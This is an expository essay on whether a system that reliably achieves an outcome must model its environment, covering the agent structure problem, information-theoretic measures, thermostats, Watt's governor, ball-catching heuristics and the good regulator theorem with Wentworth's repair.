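# Does achieving an outcome show that a system models its environment?

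## What would it mean to infer a model from an outcome?

A world model is something in a system that approximates the system's surroundings well enough to predict what will happen there. Engineers deliberately build world models into some machines. In most systems, from animals to trained neural networks, nobody has built one in, and people infer that it is there from what the system achieves. For example, they conclude that a pigeon must have some kind of map because it flies home from an unfamiliar field, or that a chess program must in some way represent the board and the rules because it beats strong players. Whether this kind of inference is sound is an old question in cybernetics and control theory, two fields that study how one system can regulate another. Artificial intelligence researchers have taken it up again because they now train agents that succeed at many tasks and whose internal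 workings are very hard to interpret.

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, argue that a perfect world model is enough for perfect performance if computation is unlimited, because the agent can look up the outcome of every action and take the best one. It is harder to say whether anything that brings about an outcome must model its environment. The paper grants that some tasks don't need a full model of the world, so the answer isn't simply yes. It therefore asks how much information about the world someone could extract from the best way of acting toward a given goal.

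They ask for a practical reason: machine learning systems are notoriously fragile, and one that does well under its training conditions may fail badly elsewhere. Anyone who could deduce from performance alone how accurately a system models the world would have some grounds for predicting when its success will carry over to new conditions, even without being able to read its internals.

### The agent-like structure problem

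Whether achieving an outcome shows that a system has a model is part of a larger question, which Scott Garrabrant worded as "Does agent-like behavior imply agent-like architecture?" According to the web page *Agent structure problem*, Garrabrant wrote a short post about it in 2019, and John Wentworth later described his own version as the "agent-like structure problem" and offered a bounty for progress.

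Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, describes both agent-like behaviour and agent structure. Something behaves like an agent if its presence changes what happens around it from what would have happened by default, and the more specific the target it hits, the more agent-like the behaviour. Something has the structure of an agent if it contains a world model, a planner that uses the model to predict the results of candidate actions, and a representation of values used to choose among the predictions. The question of whether success requires a world model is about one of these parts.

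It is hard to infer a model from an outcome because systems that behave the same way can have different internal structures. The essay *When does external behaviour imply internal structure* illustrates this with two programs that sort a list of numbers. Quicksort splits the list around a chosen element and sorts each side, while insertion sort takes the items one by one and moves each back to its place among those already sorted. Both return the same sorted list, so nobody who sees only the inputs and outputs can tell which program produced it.

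A lookup table is the extreme case. For any policy that does well over a limited time, there could be a table that pairs each possible sequence of observations with the action the policy would have taken. Altair proposes to exclude such tables by limiting the length of the system's description, since the number of rows grows exponentially with time. In the sorting essay's example, a table of all sums of two numbers with up to ten digits needs about 10²⁰ entries, while a program that carries digits fits in a few lines, so a small program that adds correctly isn't a table. Another option is to widen the range of environments until the table lacks entries for some of the possible observations. Variety also helps exclude simpler tricks. If all the environments are mazes without loops, the rule "stay against the left wall" always gets to the end, but nobody would call it an agent.

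Altair hopes for a theorem that would use a system's size, running time and performance to establish the least amount of agent structure it must have. He says this is not even a conjecture yet, because most of the terms are still undefined, and that he would find a disproof just as exciting.

A reader commenting on *When does external behaviour imply internal structure* objected in principle to inferring a system's structure from its behaviour. Imagine a box with a red button and a wire that carries current whenever somebody presses the button. The box could be a plain switch, or it could send a radio signal to a distant circuit, which does some computing and signals back to close the contact. We can tell which it is from behaviour only if we assume something about the inside, for instance that it is as simple as possible. The essay's author replied that there is more to observe, such as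 the delay between the press and the current. That seems right, but the objection still holds for the outcome alone. Delay, running time and program size are additional facts about the system, and any theorem that infers structure will have to use facts like these.

### A walk to work

For example, a person who walks to work decides each morning whether to carry an umbrella. She wants to arrive dry, but she doesn't want to carry one on sunny days.

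The system is the part of her that decides. The environment is everything outside the system that it acts on and whose condition counts as the outcome, including the weather, the street and, for this purpose, her clothes. The state is the condition of the environment at one moment, for example that it is raining at eight o'clock. The dynamics are the rule, which may involve chance, for how a state and an action produce the next state. For example, her clothes get wet if she goes out in the rain without an umbrella, but usually stay dry if she takes one. A policy is the rule she uses to choose an action based on what she observes. The outcome is the condition she arrives in.

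If she always carries the umbrella, or decides by tossing a coin, her policy is blind, meaning that her action is statistically independent of the state. If she looks out of the window first and acts on what she sees, her policy is sighted. Control engineers call this the difference between open-loop and closed-loop control.

### Three things that "modelling" can mean

Suppose she arrives dry on every rainy day and empty-handed on every clear one. What we can infer about a model from this depends heavily on what "model" means, and *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) observes that even the term "world model" lacks a precise definition. Three readings are common, and three commuters can show how they differ.

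Tom has just moved from a country without rain and doesn't know what an umbrella does. He tosses a coin once to decide whether to take an umbrella only when it rains or only when it is clear. It lands on rain, so each morning he looks out of the window and takes the umbrella if it is raining. Anybody who knows his rule and sees him leave the house can tell what the weather is. His actions therefore carry *state information*, which is information about the present condition of the world. They would carry just as much if the coin had landed the other way. But his rule carries no information about how umbrellas work, because he would have been just as likely to adopt it if umbrellas made people wetter.

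Maria behaves exactly as Tom does, but for a different reason. Her grandmother tried various habits over many years and wrote the one that worked best on a card: carry an umbrella when it rains and leave it when it's clear. Someone who learns that this is the best rule can infer that umbrellas keep rain off. The policy carries *dynamics information*, which is information about how the world works. Selection put that information there, since the rule would not have survived if umbrellas didn't keep rain off. But Maria just follows the card, without predicting what would happen if she didn't.

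Joan pictures the walk with an umbrella and without one, and compares the two. She has a *used model*, an internal part that stands for the environment and that she consults when deciding what to do.

Over a year of ordinary weather, Tom, Maria and Joan are indistinguishable. In a gale that turns every umbrella inside out, Tom and Maria still carry theirs, but Joan may work out that hers is useless and put on a raincoat, provided her picture of the walk includes wind. The choice of reading therefore matters when predicting success in new conditions. State information doesn't help with the gale, dynamics information helps only if it covers gales, and even a model that is used may omit something relevant to the new conditions.

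Researchers define world models in different ways. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines one as a bounded-error approximation of the environment's dynamics, and explicitly distinguishes this from a representation of the state alone. Its theorem concerns a model that one can compute from the policy of an agent that achieves many different goals. Such a model is implicit, so it may exist in this sense even if no part of the agent stores or uses it.

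Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, take nearly the opposite approach. They look for a representation of the state inside the network and leave the effects of actions to future work. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose neural network turns a camera picture into internal activity, then uses that activity to compute motor commands. The network contains a world model if some simple function of the internal activity gives the robot's position on a floor plan of the room. The function must be simple because an arbitrarily complicated one could produce a floor plan from nearly anything. They add that if an equally simple function could get the position directly from the camera picture, the network hasn't learned the model, because the model was already in its input.

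None of this shows that the robot uses the floor plan. Li and colleagues call the strictest case of use "causally complete", meaning that the motor commands depend on no part of the internal activity except the position on the plan. A robot could instead have a perfect floor plan in one half of its internal activity while its motors depend only on the other half. A probe would find the plan, but deleting it would not change how the robot moves. Li and colleagues therefore do not infer a model from accuracy, even perfect accuracy, and they point out that a table of move sequences could predict every next board in tic-tac-toe.

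Sometimes we already know that a system models its environment, because its designers built the model in. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) split an agent into a large network that learns to represent and predict its environment and a small controller that learns to perform a task using that network. Inferring a model from an outcome is only interesting when the designers haven't built one in.

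### Measuring the information

State information and dynamics information both have exact measures, which come from information theory. The starting point is entropy, the average uncertainty about a variable. If X is a variable that takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

in bits, where the sum runs over all possible values. Say it rains on half of all mornings. Then H(X) = ½ + ½ = 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin. If it rains on one morning in four, H(X) = ¼ × 2 + ¾ × 0.415 ≈ 0.811 bits. In a desert where it never rains the entropy is zero.

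Conditional entropy is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, once one knows another variable. With A for the action,

H(X|A) = −Σ p(x,a) log₂ p(x|a),

where the sum runs over all pairs of weather and action. Suppose rain and clear sky are equally likely, and a commuter looks through a dirty window, judges the weather correctly three times out of four in either case, and acts on her judgement. On mornings when she carries the umbrella, the chance of rain is ¾, and on the other mornings it is ¼. Either way 0.811 bits of uncertainty remain, so H(X|A) ≈ 0.811.

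Mutual information is the difference:

I(X;A) = H(X) − H(X|A) = H(A) − H(A|X).

State information is the mutual information between a system's actions and the present state. With the dirty window, where the system is right three times out of four, it is 1 − 0.811 = 0.189 bits. Being right nine times out of ten gives about 0.53 bits, a clean window gives the full bit, and a blind policy gives zero. A theorem by Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd uses state information to bound how far a controller can reduce uncertainty.

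Dynamics information is also mutual information, but between the policy and the rule by which the environment changes. An observer who thinks umbrellas are equally likely to shed rain or funnel it has 1 bit of uncertainty about the dynamics. Learning that Maria's card holds the best rule removes all of that uncertainty, while learning Tom's rule without seeing how he fares removes none, even though both commuters' actions carry 1 bit of information about the weather.

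As a measure of success, entropy has an awkward feature. Someone who arrives drenched every single day has an outcome with zero entropy, just like someone who always arrives dry. To bring in which outcome one wants, one can use the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares a distribution P with another distribution Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) log₂ (p(x)/q(x)).

The divergence D(P‖Q) is never negative, and it is zero only when P and Q are the same. Suppose P gives an even chance of arriving wet or dry, and the target Q gives a one-quarter chance of wet and a three-quarters chance of dry. D(P‖Q) is then ½ log₂ 2 + ½ log₂ ⅔ ≈ 0.208 bits. Swapping the two gives D(Q‖P) = ¼ log₂ ½ + ¾ log₂ 1.5 ≈ 0.189 bits, so the order matters and the divergence isn't a distance in the ordinary sense. If Q gives probability zero to something that happens under P, the divergence is infinite.

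*An Introductory Review of Information Theory in the Context of Computational Neuroscience* (2011) explains that mutual information is a Kullback-Leibler divergence. It compares the joint distribution of two variables with the distribution they would have if they were independent. For the commuter at the dirty window, this comparison gives 0.189 bits, and the match with the earlier figure is not a coincidence.

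### An environment that runs on

So far we have treated each morning separately. But many goals take a sequence of actions, and the standard setting for these is a controlled Markov process. It consists of a list of states, a list of actions, and the probabilities of the possible next states for each state and action. Those probabilities depend only on the present state and action. Richens and colleagues describe it as a Markov decision process (the usual framework for learning by reward) without the reward.

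To get a small one out of the umbrella, take the state to be the walker's coat, either dry or wet, and treat the weather as chance. Every hour she goes out again and either carries the umbrella or leaves it. Say rain falls in half of all hours, whatever happened before, and gets past the umbrella in one rainy hour out of five. A wet coat on which no rain falls dries within the hour half the time. The dynamics are then:

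| Coat now | Action | Dry next hour | Wet next hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | Carry | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Dry | Leave | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Wet | Carry | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Wet | Leave | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Each row adds up to one, so four numbers describe these dynamics completely. A world model in the sense of Richens and colleagues is a list of estimates of these numbers, each within a stated error of the true value.

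If the walker picks one fixed action for each state, she has four possible policies. Always carrying the umbrella keeps the coat dry in about 82% of hours over the long run. Carrying it only when the coat is dry gives 71%, carrying it only when the coat is wet gives 47%, and never carrying it gives 33%. So the best policy for a dry coat is a blind one, which uses zero bits of information about the state. But someone who hadn't seen the table and learned only that this policy is the best of the four could rule out every table in which leaving the umbrella at home does better in either state. How many bits of information they would gain depends on which tables seemed possible beforehand.

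## Can a system reach an outcome without modelling anything?

A system can reach an outcome without modelling anything. In the earlier example, the best way for the walker to keep the coat dry was to carry the umbrella every hour, whatever state the coat was in. Many other systems succeed without a model, for quite different reasons. A sound argument from success to a model has to exclude all of these systems, so it helps to know why each one succeeds.

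### When the environment does the work

A ball released anywhere inside a smooth bowl rolls down, overshoots, rolls back, and eventually comes to rest at the bottom. If an observer at first thinks the ball is equally likely to be in any of eight places, her uncertainty falls from 3 bits to zero once it has settled. The shape of the bowl leads every starting point to the same end point, and friction turns the ball's energy into heat, so the ball reaches the bottom without anything measuring its position or choosing an action.

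A manufactured device can achieve an outcome without modelling its environment. Foam earplugs, for example, reduce the sound that reaches the eardrum, whatever the sound is. A plug that cuts noise by 30 decibels lets through a thousandth of its power, and it treats a lawnmower and a voice in much the same way. Because the plug's action is fixed, it carries no information about the state of the environment.

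Noise-cancelling headphones use a microphone to pick up the incoming sound and a loudspeaker to play the same wave upside down, so that the two nearly cancel. This requires very good information about the state of the sound. Suppose the loudspeaker's wave has the right shape but arrives a tenth of a millisecond late. For a hum at 100 hertz, that is a hundredth of a cycle, and about 6% of the wave's height remains. At 1,000 hertz, 62% remains. At 5,000 hertz, the delay is half a cycle, so the peaks of the two waves coincide and the headphones double the wave's height.

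Earplugs and noise-cancelling headphones can produce the same quiet, but only the headphones need to detect the sound. Touchette and Lloyd's theorem therefore supports conclusions only from how much a controller outperforms the best possible blind policy, one that acts without sensing its environment.

### Feedback in place of prediction

A thermostat does take in state information, but very little. Suppose a house loses 200 watts for each degree it is warmer than the outside air. When it is 5 °C outside, keeping the house at 20 °C takes 3 kilowatts. The owner could set a heater to 3 kilowatts and leave it alone, but if the outside temperature then fell to −5 °C, the house would cool to 10 °C. To prevent this by prediction, she would need a weather forecast and a good estimate of the heat loss.

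A thermostat can keep a room near 20 °C without modelling the room or the weather. It switches a 6-kilowatt heater on when the room falls below 19.5 °C and off when it rises above 20.5 °C. The heater runs about half the time when it is 5 °C outside, and about five sixths of the time at −5 °C. If a slightly open window increases the heat loss by half on the milder day, the heater runs about three quarters of the time. No part of the thermostat calculates these fractions, which result from the feedback loop between the switch, the heater and the room.

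The thermostat does depend on the heater warming the room. If an electrician connects the same switch to an air conditioner, the air conditioner comes on when the room is too cold and stays on. Like Maria's card, the wiring reflects a fact about the dynamics that somebody else knew. Feedback also works badly when effects take a long time to arrive. A heated concrete floor can keep giving off heat for hours after the heater stops, so a controller that predicts the temperature may do much better.

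Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, argued in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) that much intelligent behaviour does not need models. A typical robot of the time built a model of the room from its sensor readings, planned a route through the model and only then moved. Brooks thought the model was mostly a hindrance, because it was slow to build and went out of date as soon as somebody moved a chair. His slogan was that the world is its own best model. It is always up to date and leaves nothing out, so a robot does better to sense it often than to keep a copy.

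Rodney Brooks's robots had several layers of control running at once, each connecting sensors to motors without a shared map. In one robot, the lowest layer steered away from nearby objects that its sonar detected, another chose a new random heading about every ten seconds, and a third drove towards distant places. Herbert, a robot that Jonathan Connell built in Brooks's laboratory, collected drink cans from people's desks. Its hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between the fingers, so a person could hand it a can.

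These robots show that a machine can get around a cluttered office without a map of it, but not that sensing can replace prediction everywhere. A robot can sense only what is in range of its sensors at the moment, and it can't tell by looking whether a plank will hold its weight.

Brooks also claimed less than his title suggests. Jordanous borrows the title for a historical review, *Intelligence without Representation* (2020), and quotes Brooks's complaint that critics took him to advocate "absolutely no representation". He rejected an objective model of the world, with separate objects that the robot identifies and tracks over time, but allowed partial representations that serve a single task. In the terms used here, his robots had plenty of state information but no general used model.

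### Do the governor's arms represent anything?

Philosophers have argued about the same question over a much older machine, James Watt's steam engine governor. Watt needed to keep the engine's flywheel turning at a constant speed despite changes in load and steam pressure. He connected a vertical spindle to the flywheel and hung two hinged arms from it, each with a metal ball at its end. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outward and upward, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When the engine slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens.

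In steady rotation, and if the arms themselves weigh very little, their angle θ from the vertical satisfies

cos θ = g / (l ω²),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, l is the length of an arm and ω is the speed of the spindle in radians per second. With arms half a metre long, 55 turns a minute gives an angle of about 54°, 60 turns gives 60° and 65 turns gives 65°. (Below about 42 turns a minute the arms just hang down.) Anyone who can see the arms can therefore work out the speed of the engine, as long as it runs steadily.

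In *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), Tim van Gelder compared Watt's governor with an imaginary governor that works by computation. The imaginary governor measures the speed, compares it with the desired speed, calculates the change in steam pressure needed and the valve adjustment that will produce it, and then adjusts the valve. It has symbols for speed and pressure and carries out operations on them in order. Watt's governor does the same job without these symbols or operations. Van Gelder proposed that cognition may be more like Watt's governor than like a computer.

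Van Gelder gave several reasons not to call the arm angle a representation of the engine's speed. If something is a representation, describing it as one should help to explain the system, but the standard explanations of the governor "never talk about representations". The correlation between angle and speed isn't enough, because many things correlate without representing each other. This correlation is also exact only when the engine runs steadily, since the arms take a moment to catch up after a sudden change of load. His deepest reason was that the arm angle and the engine's speed continuously affect each other, with the arms acting through the valve. He thought that "standing in for" was too simple a notion for this relation.

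Bechtel (1998), in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, replied that the arm angle does represent the speed. On his account, something represents a condition of the world if it carries information about that condition for a user, and the user acts on that information. In the governor, the flywheel's speed is the condition, the arm angle carries the information, and the valve uses it. Engineers' explanation of the governor relies on this relation whether or not they use the word "representation". The parts work on different physical principles. Steam pressure and resistance determine the speed of the flywheel, centrifugal force converts this speed into an angle, and a mechanical linkage converts the angle into a valve opening. For Bechtel, we understand why the mechanism works only once we see that the angle stands in for the speed.

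Bechtel's account also addresses the worry about correlation, because he follows the philosopher Ruth Millikan in holding that a thing can represent something without being reliable. If a radiation detector was never exposed to a leak and gave only false alarms, its alarms would still represent leaks, because their function is to signal them. By the same reasoning, arms that briefly lag behind the engine, or that rust in a raised position, still represent its speed, but wrongly.

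Van Gelder and Bechtel agree about the physics, and roughly agree that a representation is something that stands in for something else. But they mean different things by "model". Bechtel requires only state information that some part of the system uses. Van Gelder requires something closer to the imaginary governor, with internal items that a process operates on and that have to appear in the explanation. Tonneau (2011), in *Metaphor and Truth*, also thinks different conceptions of representation probably explain the disagreement. He quotes Haselager and colleagues, who complained in 2003 that cognitive science could not tolerate such conflict over such a simple machine.

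Tonneau was reviewing a book by the philosopher William Ramsey, who has a stricter standard for representation than Bechtel. Ramsey says that a part that merely responds reliably to something is a receptor, even if it was designed to respond. His example is the firing pin of a gun, which is designed to pass the pull of the trigger on to the cartridge but represents nothing. A real representation shares the structure of what it represents, and the system uses it as a substitute when solving a problem, as a rat might use an internal map of a maze.

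By this standard, the governor's arms look much more like a firing pin than a map. Even if Bechtel is right, the arms stand only for the present speed, and no part of the governor stands for what would happen to the speed if the valve opened further. The governor's success under changing loads is therefore good evidence of state information, as both sides could accept, but it is no evidence of a used model like Joan's, which let her compare actions before taking one.

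### A rule for catching a ball

Catching a ball seems to require prediction, since the fielder has only about three seconds to reach the spot where it will land. *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies* (Belousov, Neumann and colleagues, 2016) describes two theories of how people do it. In one, the fielder uses an internal model of how balls fly to predict the landing point. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer defends the other, in which air resistance, wind and spin make prediction too hard, so the fielder follows a simple rule of looking at the ball, starting to run, and adjusting speed to keep the angle of gaze constant.

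The physicist Seville Chapman had worked out a more exact version in 1968. Let α be the angle between the ground and the line from the fielder's eye to the ball. Ignore air resistance and the height of the eye. If the ball moves horizontally at speed u and stays in the air for a time T, then at time t its height is ½ g t (T − t), and it still has a horizontal distance u (T − t) to go. For a fielder who is already standing at the landing point,

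tan α = ½ g t (T − t) / (u (T − t)) = g t / 2u.

The unknown flight time cancels, so tan α rises at a steady rate. It also rises steadily if the fielder starts beyond the landing point and runs in at the constant speed w that gets him there just as the ball lands. His distance from the ball is then (u + w)(T − t), so tan α = g t / [2(u + w)].

Suppose a ball travels 15 metres in 3 seconds, a fielder starts 6 metres beyond its landing point, and α is the angle of elevation from the fielder to the ball. If he runs in at 2 metres per second, tan α rises by 0.70 every second. If he stands still, it rises by 0.61 in the first second and 0.28 in the next, then drops to zero as the ball lands in front of him. The rule is to run forward if the rise slows down and back if it speeds up. A fielder who follows it doesn't need to know the speed of the ball, the strength of gravity or the landing point.

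Belousov and colleagues asked whether such rules could be the best way to catch a ball. They simulated a catcher who sees the ball imperfectly and with a delay, tires as he runs, and runs more slowly backwards than forwards. At every step, the catcher estimates where the ball is and how uncertain that estimate is, then plans the whole run using a model of the ball's flight. He makes the first move of the plan, looks again and replans, with no catching rule programmed in.

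With the 15-metre ball, his behaviour nevertheless matched all four of the main rules in the literature, about as precisely as people's behaviour does in experiments. For example, the tangent of the gaze angle rose steadily, and the compass direction from catcher to ball stayed constant to within five degrees. All four rules still held when the researchers doubled the distances.

The rules failed when the ball flew over the catcher's head and he couldn't reach the landing point by running backwards. He turned away from the ball, sprinted, and turned round again near the end. In such catches, a long reaction delay combined with reliable predictions made him run straight to the predicted spot, while unreliable predictions made him turn to look several times. He missed when both the delay and the uncertainty were large.

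The paper presents this as a reconciliation of the two theories, and the behaviour does fit both. But it doesn't settle whether a human fielder uses a model, because a person can follow an optimal rule without doing any optimising. The simulated catcher certainly uses a model, since the researchers wrote it. A second catcher who had learned only the gaze rule would make the same easy catches without one. The optimisation, and the model if there was one, could have been part of the process that gave him the rule, such as years of practice or advice from a coach who had seen what works. The rule would then carry information about the dynamics, as Maria's card does.

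The long catch is better evidence. Belousov and colleagues cite an observation that the best outfielders can turn their backs on the ball, run to the landing point and wait. A fielder who isn't looking at the ball can't be adjusting to the angle of his gaze, so he must have got some information about the landing point from his first look. He might still be using a learned association between how a flight starts and where to run, rather than simulating the flight.

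A fixed plan can also be mistaken for feedback. Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Solvable models of learning to pursue a moving target*, calculated the best way for a pursuer to reach a moving target when the pursuer receives a description of the target's motion at the start and then commits to a whole sequence of movements. They call this open-loop control, though the policy isn't blind in the sense used here, since the plan depends on the description. If only effort is penalised, the best plan is a straight line towards where the target will end up. If distance from the target along the way is also penalised, the best path stays close to the target for most of the time. This path looks like a chase, even though the pursuer receives no information after the start.

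Vastola and Rajan also studied how a pursuer could learn such plans by trial and error. Their learner is just a set of coefficients that turn the description into a movement at each moment. When only effort is penalised, the trained learner heads for the target's future position, although no separate step predicts that position. Someone who knew the coefficients could still work out that position from the learner's movements. The coefficients therefore contain information about how targets move, but again they are not a model that the pursuer consults.

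### Answers written down in advance

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined an extreme case of a machine that relies on stored answers. The machine takes the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell from a typed conversation whether the other party is a person. Programmers list every sensible conversation of a certain length. When the judge types a line, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with it and types the next line. When the judge replies, the machine finds one that begins with all three lines, and so on. It converses as well as the people who wrote the list, but Block thought that it had the intelligence of a toaster and that all the intelligence belonged to the programmers.

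Nobody could build this machine. Even if conversations were only a hundred words long, with ten sensible choices for each word, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ of them, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block was attacking a definition of intelligence, so he needed only a case that was possible in principle. A limit on size, like the one Altair proposes, would exclude his machine.

But some useful tables are small enough to build. Programmers have worked out the result of every chess position with up to seven pieces, and these results give a best move for each position. A program that only looked up moves would play these endings perfectly, without considering what its opponent might do. The programmers calculated the results by working backwards from checkmate according to the rules of chess, so the table is full of information about the dynamics of the game. If the rules for how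 the knight moves changed, many of the entries would be wrong, and the program would have no way to correct them.

### What an inference would need besides success

Success alone, then, proves nothing about models, and any valid inference from success needs a further condition. There are at least five candidates.

Achieving an outcome might mean doing better than any blind policy could, where a blind policy is one that doesn't use observations. This condition excludes the bowl and the earplugs and guarantees that the system has some information about the state of its environment, but a thermostat easily meets it.

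A system might be robust, meaning it still reaches the outcome when something interferes. A heater with a fixed setting is not robust, but a ball in a bowl is, even though it models nothing, because it rolls back down when pushed up the side. Robustness is therefore weak evidence of modelling unless the disturbances are varied and strong.

Its memory might be limited. That disposes of Block's machine, whose list is impossibly long, but the gaze rule fits in a sentence.

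A system that models its environment might achieve many goals. A table of winning chess moves is little help to a player who wants to lose, or to get a knight into a corner. Achieving many goals is evidence of a model only if the goals differ in what they require, because a thermostat with a dial can hold any of twenty temperatures by the same rule.

Finally, the system might keep succeeding when its environment changes. Whether it does depends heavily on which changes are chosen. A thermostat can still keep a room warm when someone opens a window, but not when someone replaces the heater with a cooler.

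## Did cybernetics and control theory prove that a good controller must be a model?

That list omits optimal performance. Perhaps a system that does as well as possible must contain a model, even though one that merely does well need not. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, claimed to have proved roughly this. They thought their proof made model-making compulsory for engineers, who had treated it as optional, and left no doubt that the brain models its environment. According to *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, the paper has more than 1,700 citations.

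The theorem is correct, but it proves much less than its title suggests. A few years later, control theorists proved a different result, the internal model principle, which does show that certain controllers must contain a copy of something outside them, but they copy only a very small part of the world.

### The good regulator theorem

In Conant and Ashby's theorem, S is the state of the environment (which they confusingly call "the system"), R is the regulator's action and Z is the outcome. A fixed function ψ determines the outcome from the action and state, so Z = ψ(R, S). The probabilities of the states are also fixed, so only the policy p(R|S), the probability of each action in each state, can be chosen.

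Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcome, H(Z), as low as possible. They prefer one that doesn't randomise needlessly when several are optimal, and "simple" means only this in the theorem.

For example, suppose a gardener checks the weather every evening and then decides what to do about her greenhouse. Frosty, mild and warm nights are equally likely, and the function ψ is:

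| Night | Heat | Leave alone | Open vents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frosty | Right | Too cold | Too cold |
| Mild | Too hot | Right | Right |
| Warm | Too hot | Too hot | Right |

Suppose she leaves the greenhouse alone on mild nights and opens the vents on warm ones, but on frosty nights she tosses a coin to decide whether to heat it. The temperature is then right on five nights out of six and too low on the other, so the entropy of the outcome is 0.650 bits. The entropy falls to 0.414 bits if she heats the greenhouse on three frosty nights out of four, and to zero if she heats it on all of them.

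The proof relies on the fact that making two probabilities more unequal always lowers the entropy. Suppose outcome a is at least as likely as outcome b, and we move a small probability δ from b to a. The entropy then changes at the rate

dH/dδ = log₂ [(p_b − δ) / (p_a + δ)],

which is negative because the top of the fraction is smaller than the bottom.

Suppose an optimal regulator sometimes produced outcome a and sometimes outcome b in the same state. It could instead always produce whichever of the two is more likely overall in that state. This would make the overall probabilities of a and b more unequal and lower the entropy, which is impossible if the regulator was already optimal. So under an optimal policy, each state leads to only one outcome.

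The regulator might still choose at random between actions with the same outcome. On mild nights, the gardener could toss a coin to decide whether to open the vents, and the temperature would be right either way. Conant and Ashby count this as unnecessary complexity. Without the random choice, the regulator takes exactly one action in each state, so the action is a function of the state, R = h(S), which completes the proof.

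### From a function to a model

The paper's abstract says that the best and simplest regulator must be "isomorphic" with what it regulates, which normally means that the two match one-to-one. The theorem doesn't show this. The gardener could take a different action on each kind of night, and her actions would then carry 1.585 bits of information about the weather. She could also open the vents on both mild and warm nights. Her actions would then carry only 0.918 bits, and nobody could tell from them whether a night was mild or warm. Both rules are optimal and deterministic.

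The function can even be constant. Suppose the gardener buys a heater so strong that the greenhouse gets too hot even on frosty nights. If she heats every night, the greenhouse is too hot every night, so the outcome never varies and its entropy is zero. By the theorem's standard she is a perfect regulator and her rule is a model of the weather, although she ignores the weather and overheats her plants. Richens and colleagues object that the policy may be constant, and they don't consider a deterministic policy meaningful evidence that an agent has a model.

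In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), John Wentworth writes that Conant and Ashby's paper may have the most misleading title and summary he has ever seen on a math paper. He points out that they describe a regulator that gets information about a disturbance, but their proof lets it choose an action for each state as though it knew the state perfectly. Such a regulator doesn't need to work anything out, and a device that copied its input to its output would count as a model, however complex the environment was.

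The word "every" in Conant and Ashby's title is also wrong. They grant that a regulator with needless randomness can be just as successful without being a model. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues make the same point in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025). They then prove a theorem that does cover every good regulator, but in it an observer attributes the model to the regulator.

Conant and Ashby recognized that "model" is hard to define. They start with a tabletop replica of Chartres cathedral, which everyone would call a model, then consider a relief model of Switzerland with exaggerated heights and a subway map on which only the connections are right. They find no natural point at which things stop being models. They even worry that adjusting the definitions could make almost any claim true, including the one in their title. The worry was reasonable, because the definition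 they settled on requires only a mapping from states to actions.

Such a mapping provides at most information about the state, and none if it is constant. If Tom tossed a coin once to choose a rule for when to use his umbrella, he would qualify as a model of the weather, because his action depends only on whether it is raining. The theorem doesn't require a regulator to predict what will happen next or what its actions would lead to.

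### Wentworth's repair

Wentworth tried to find conditions under which an optimal regulator would have to build an internal model. He first supposed that the regulator must act on some data X, such as a barometer reading, without observing the state S. If X always determines S, Conant and Ashby's proof still works, and the action is again a function of S.

If the data leave some doubt, the regulator has to rely on the probabilities of the states given the data, P(S|X), which statisticians call the posterior. At this step Wentworth also changes the measure of success from low entropy to high expected utility, the average value of the outcomes. For data x, the best action r is the one that maximises

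Σ P(s|x) u(r, s),

where the sum runs over the states s, and u(r, s) is the value of taking action r in state s. The data affect this sum only through the posterior. So if two barometer readings give the same posterior, they pose exactly the same problem, and a regulator that responded to them differently would be varying its action for no reason.

Wentworth wasn't sure that this also holds when the aim is low entropy, because the best response to one reading can then depend on the responses to others. If a greenhouse is always too cold after one reading and always too hot after another, the outcome has no entropy given either reading, but it has one bit overall if the readings are equally likely. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* proves the result for low entropy too, but notes that all the versions so far are about behaviour, so a regulator might act exactly as if it had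 calculated the posterior without having calculated anything.

To draw a conclusion about what is inside the regulator, Wentworth splits the information it receives into two parts. The regulator first receives the data X and stores a summary of them, M. Later it receives Y, which specifies which of many possible tasks it faces, and it must choose an action using only M and Y. Wentworth then asks what M must contain if it is the smallest summary that still allows the best action in every task.

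Suppose a woman reads her weather instruments at dawn and leaves a note for her husband, who finds out only later what he has to do that day. He may have to walk to town, in which case an umbrella is worth carrying if the chance of rain is above 30%. Or he may have to do the laundry, in which case it is worth hanging outside if the chance of rain is below 60%. The instruments give four equally likely sets of readings:

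| Readings | Chance of rain | Umbrella | Laundry | Smallest note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low pressure, west wind | 80% | Carry | Indoors | A |
| Low pressure, south wind | 80% | Carry | Indoors | A |
| Steady pressure | 50% | Carry | Outside | B |
| High pressure | 10% | Leave | Outside | C |

She needs three notes, one for each chance of rain. The two sets of readings that give an 80% chance can share a note, because the best action is the same for both whatever the task. The 50% reading needs a separate note because of the laundry, and the 10% reading needs one because of the umbrella.

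Wentworth's proof follows the same reasoning. For brevity, he assumes a single best strategy. If two sets of data give the same posterior, they have the same best action in every task, so the smallest summary doesn't separate them. If they give different posteriors, the summary must separate them as long as at least one possible task has a different best action under each. He calls a set of tasks sufficiently rich if it includes such a task for every pair of different posteriors. The summary is therefore the same exactly when the posterior is the same, and anyone who knows how the summary encodes the data can recover the posterior from it.

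The theorem depends on the variety of tasks. If the husband only ever walked to town, the note would only have to say "carry" or "leave", which takes 0.811 bits on average. Like Maria's card, it would give an instruction, and he couldn't tell from it whether the chance of rain was 50% or 80%. With both tasks possible, the smallest note takes 1.5 bits.

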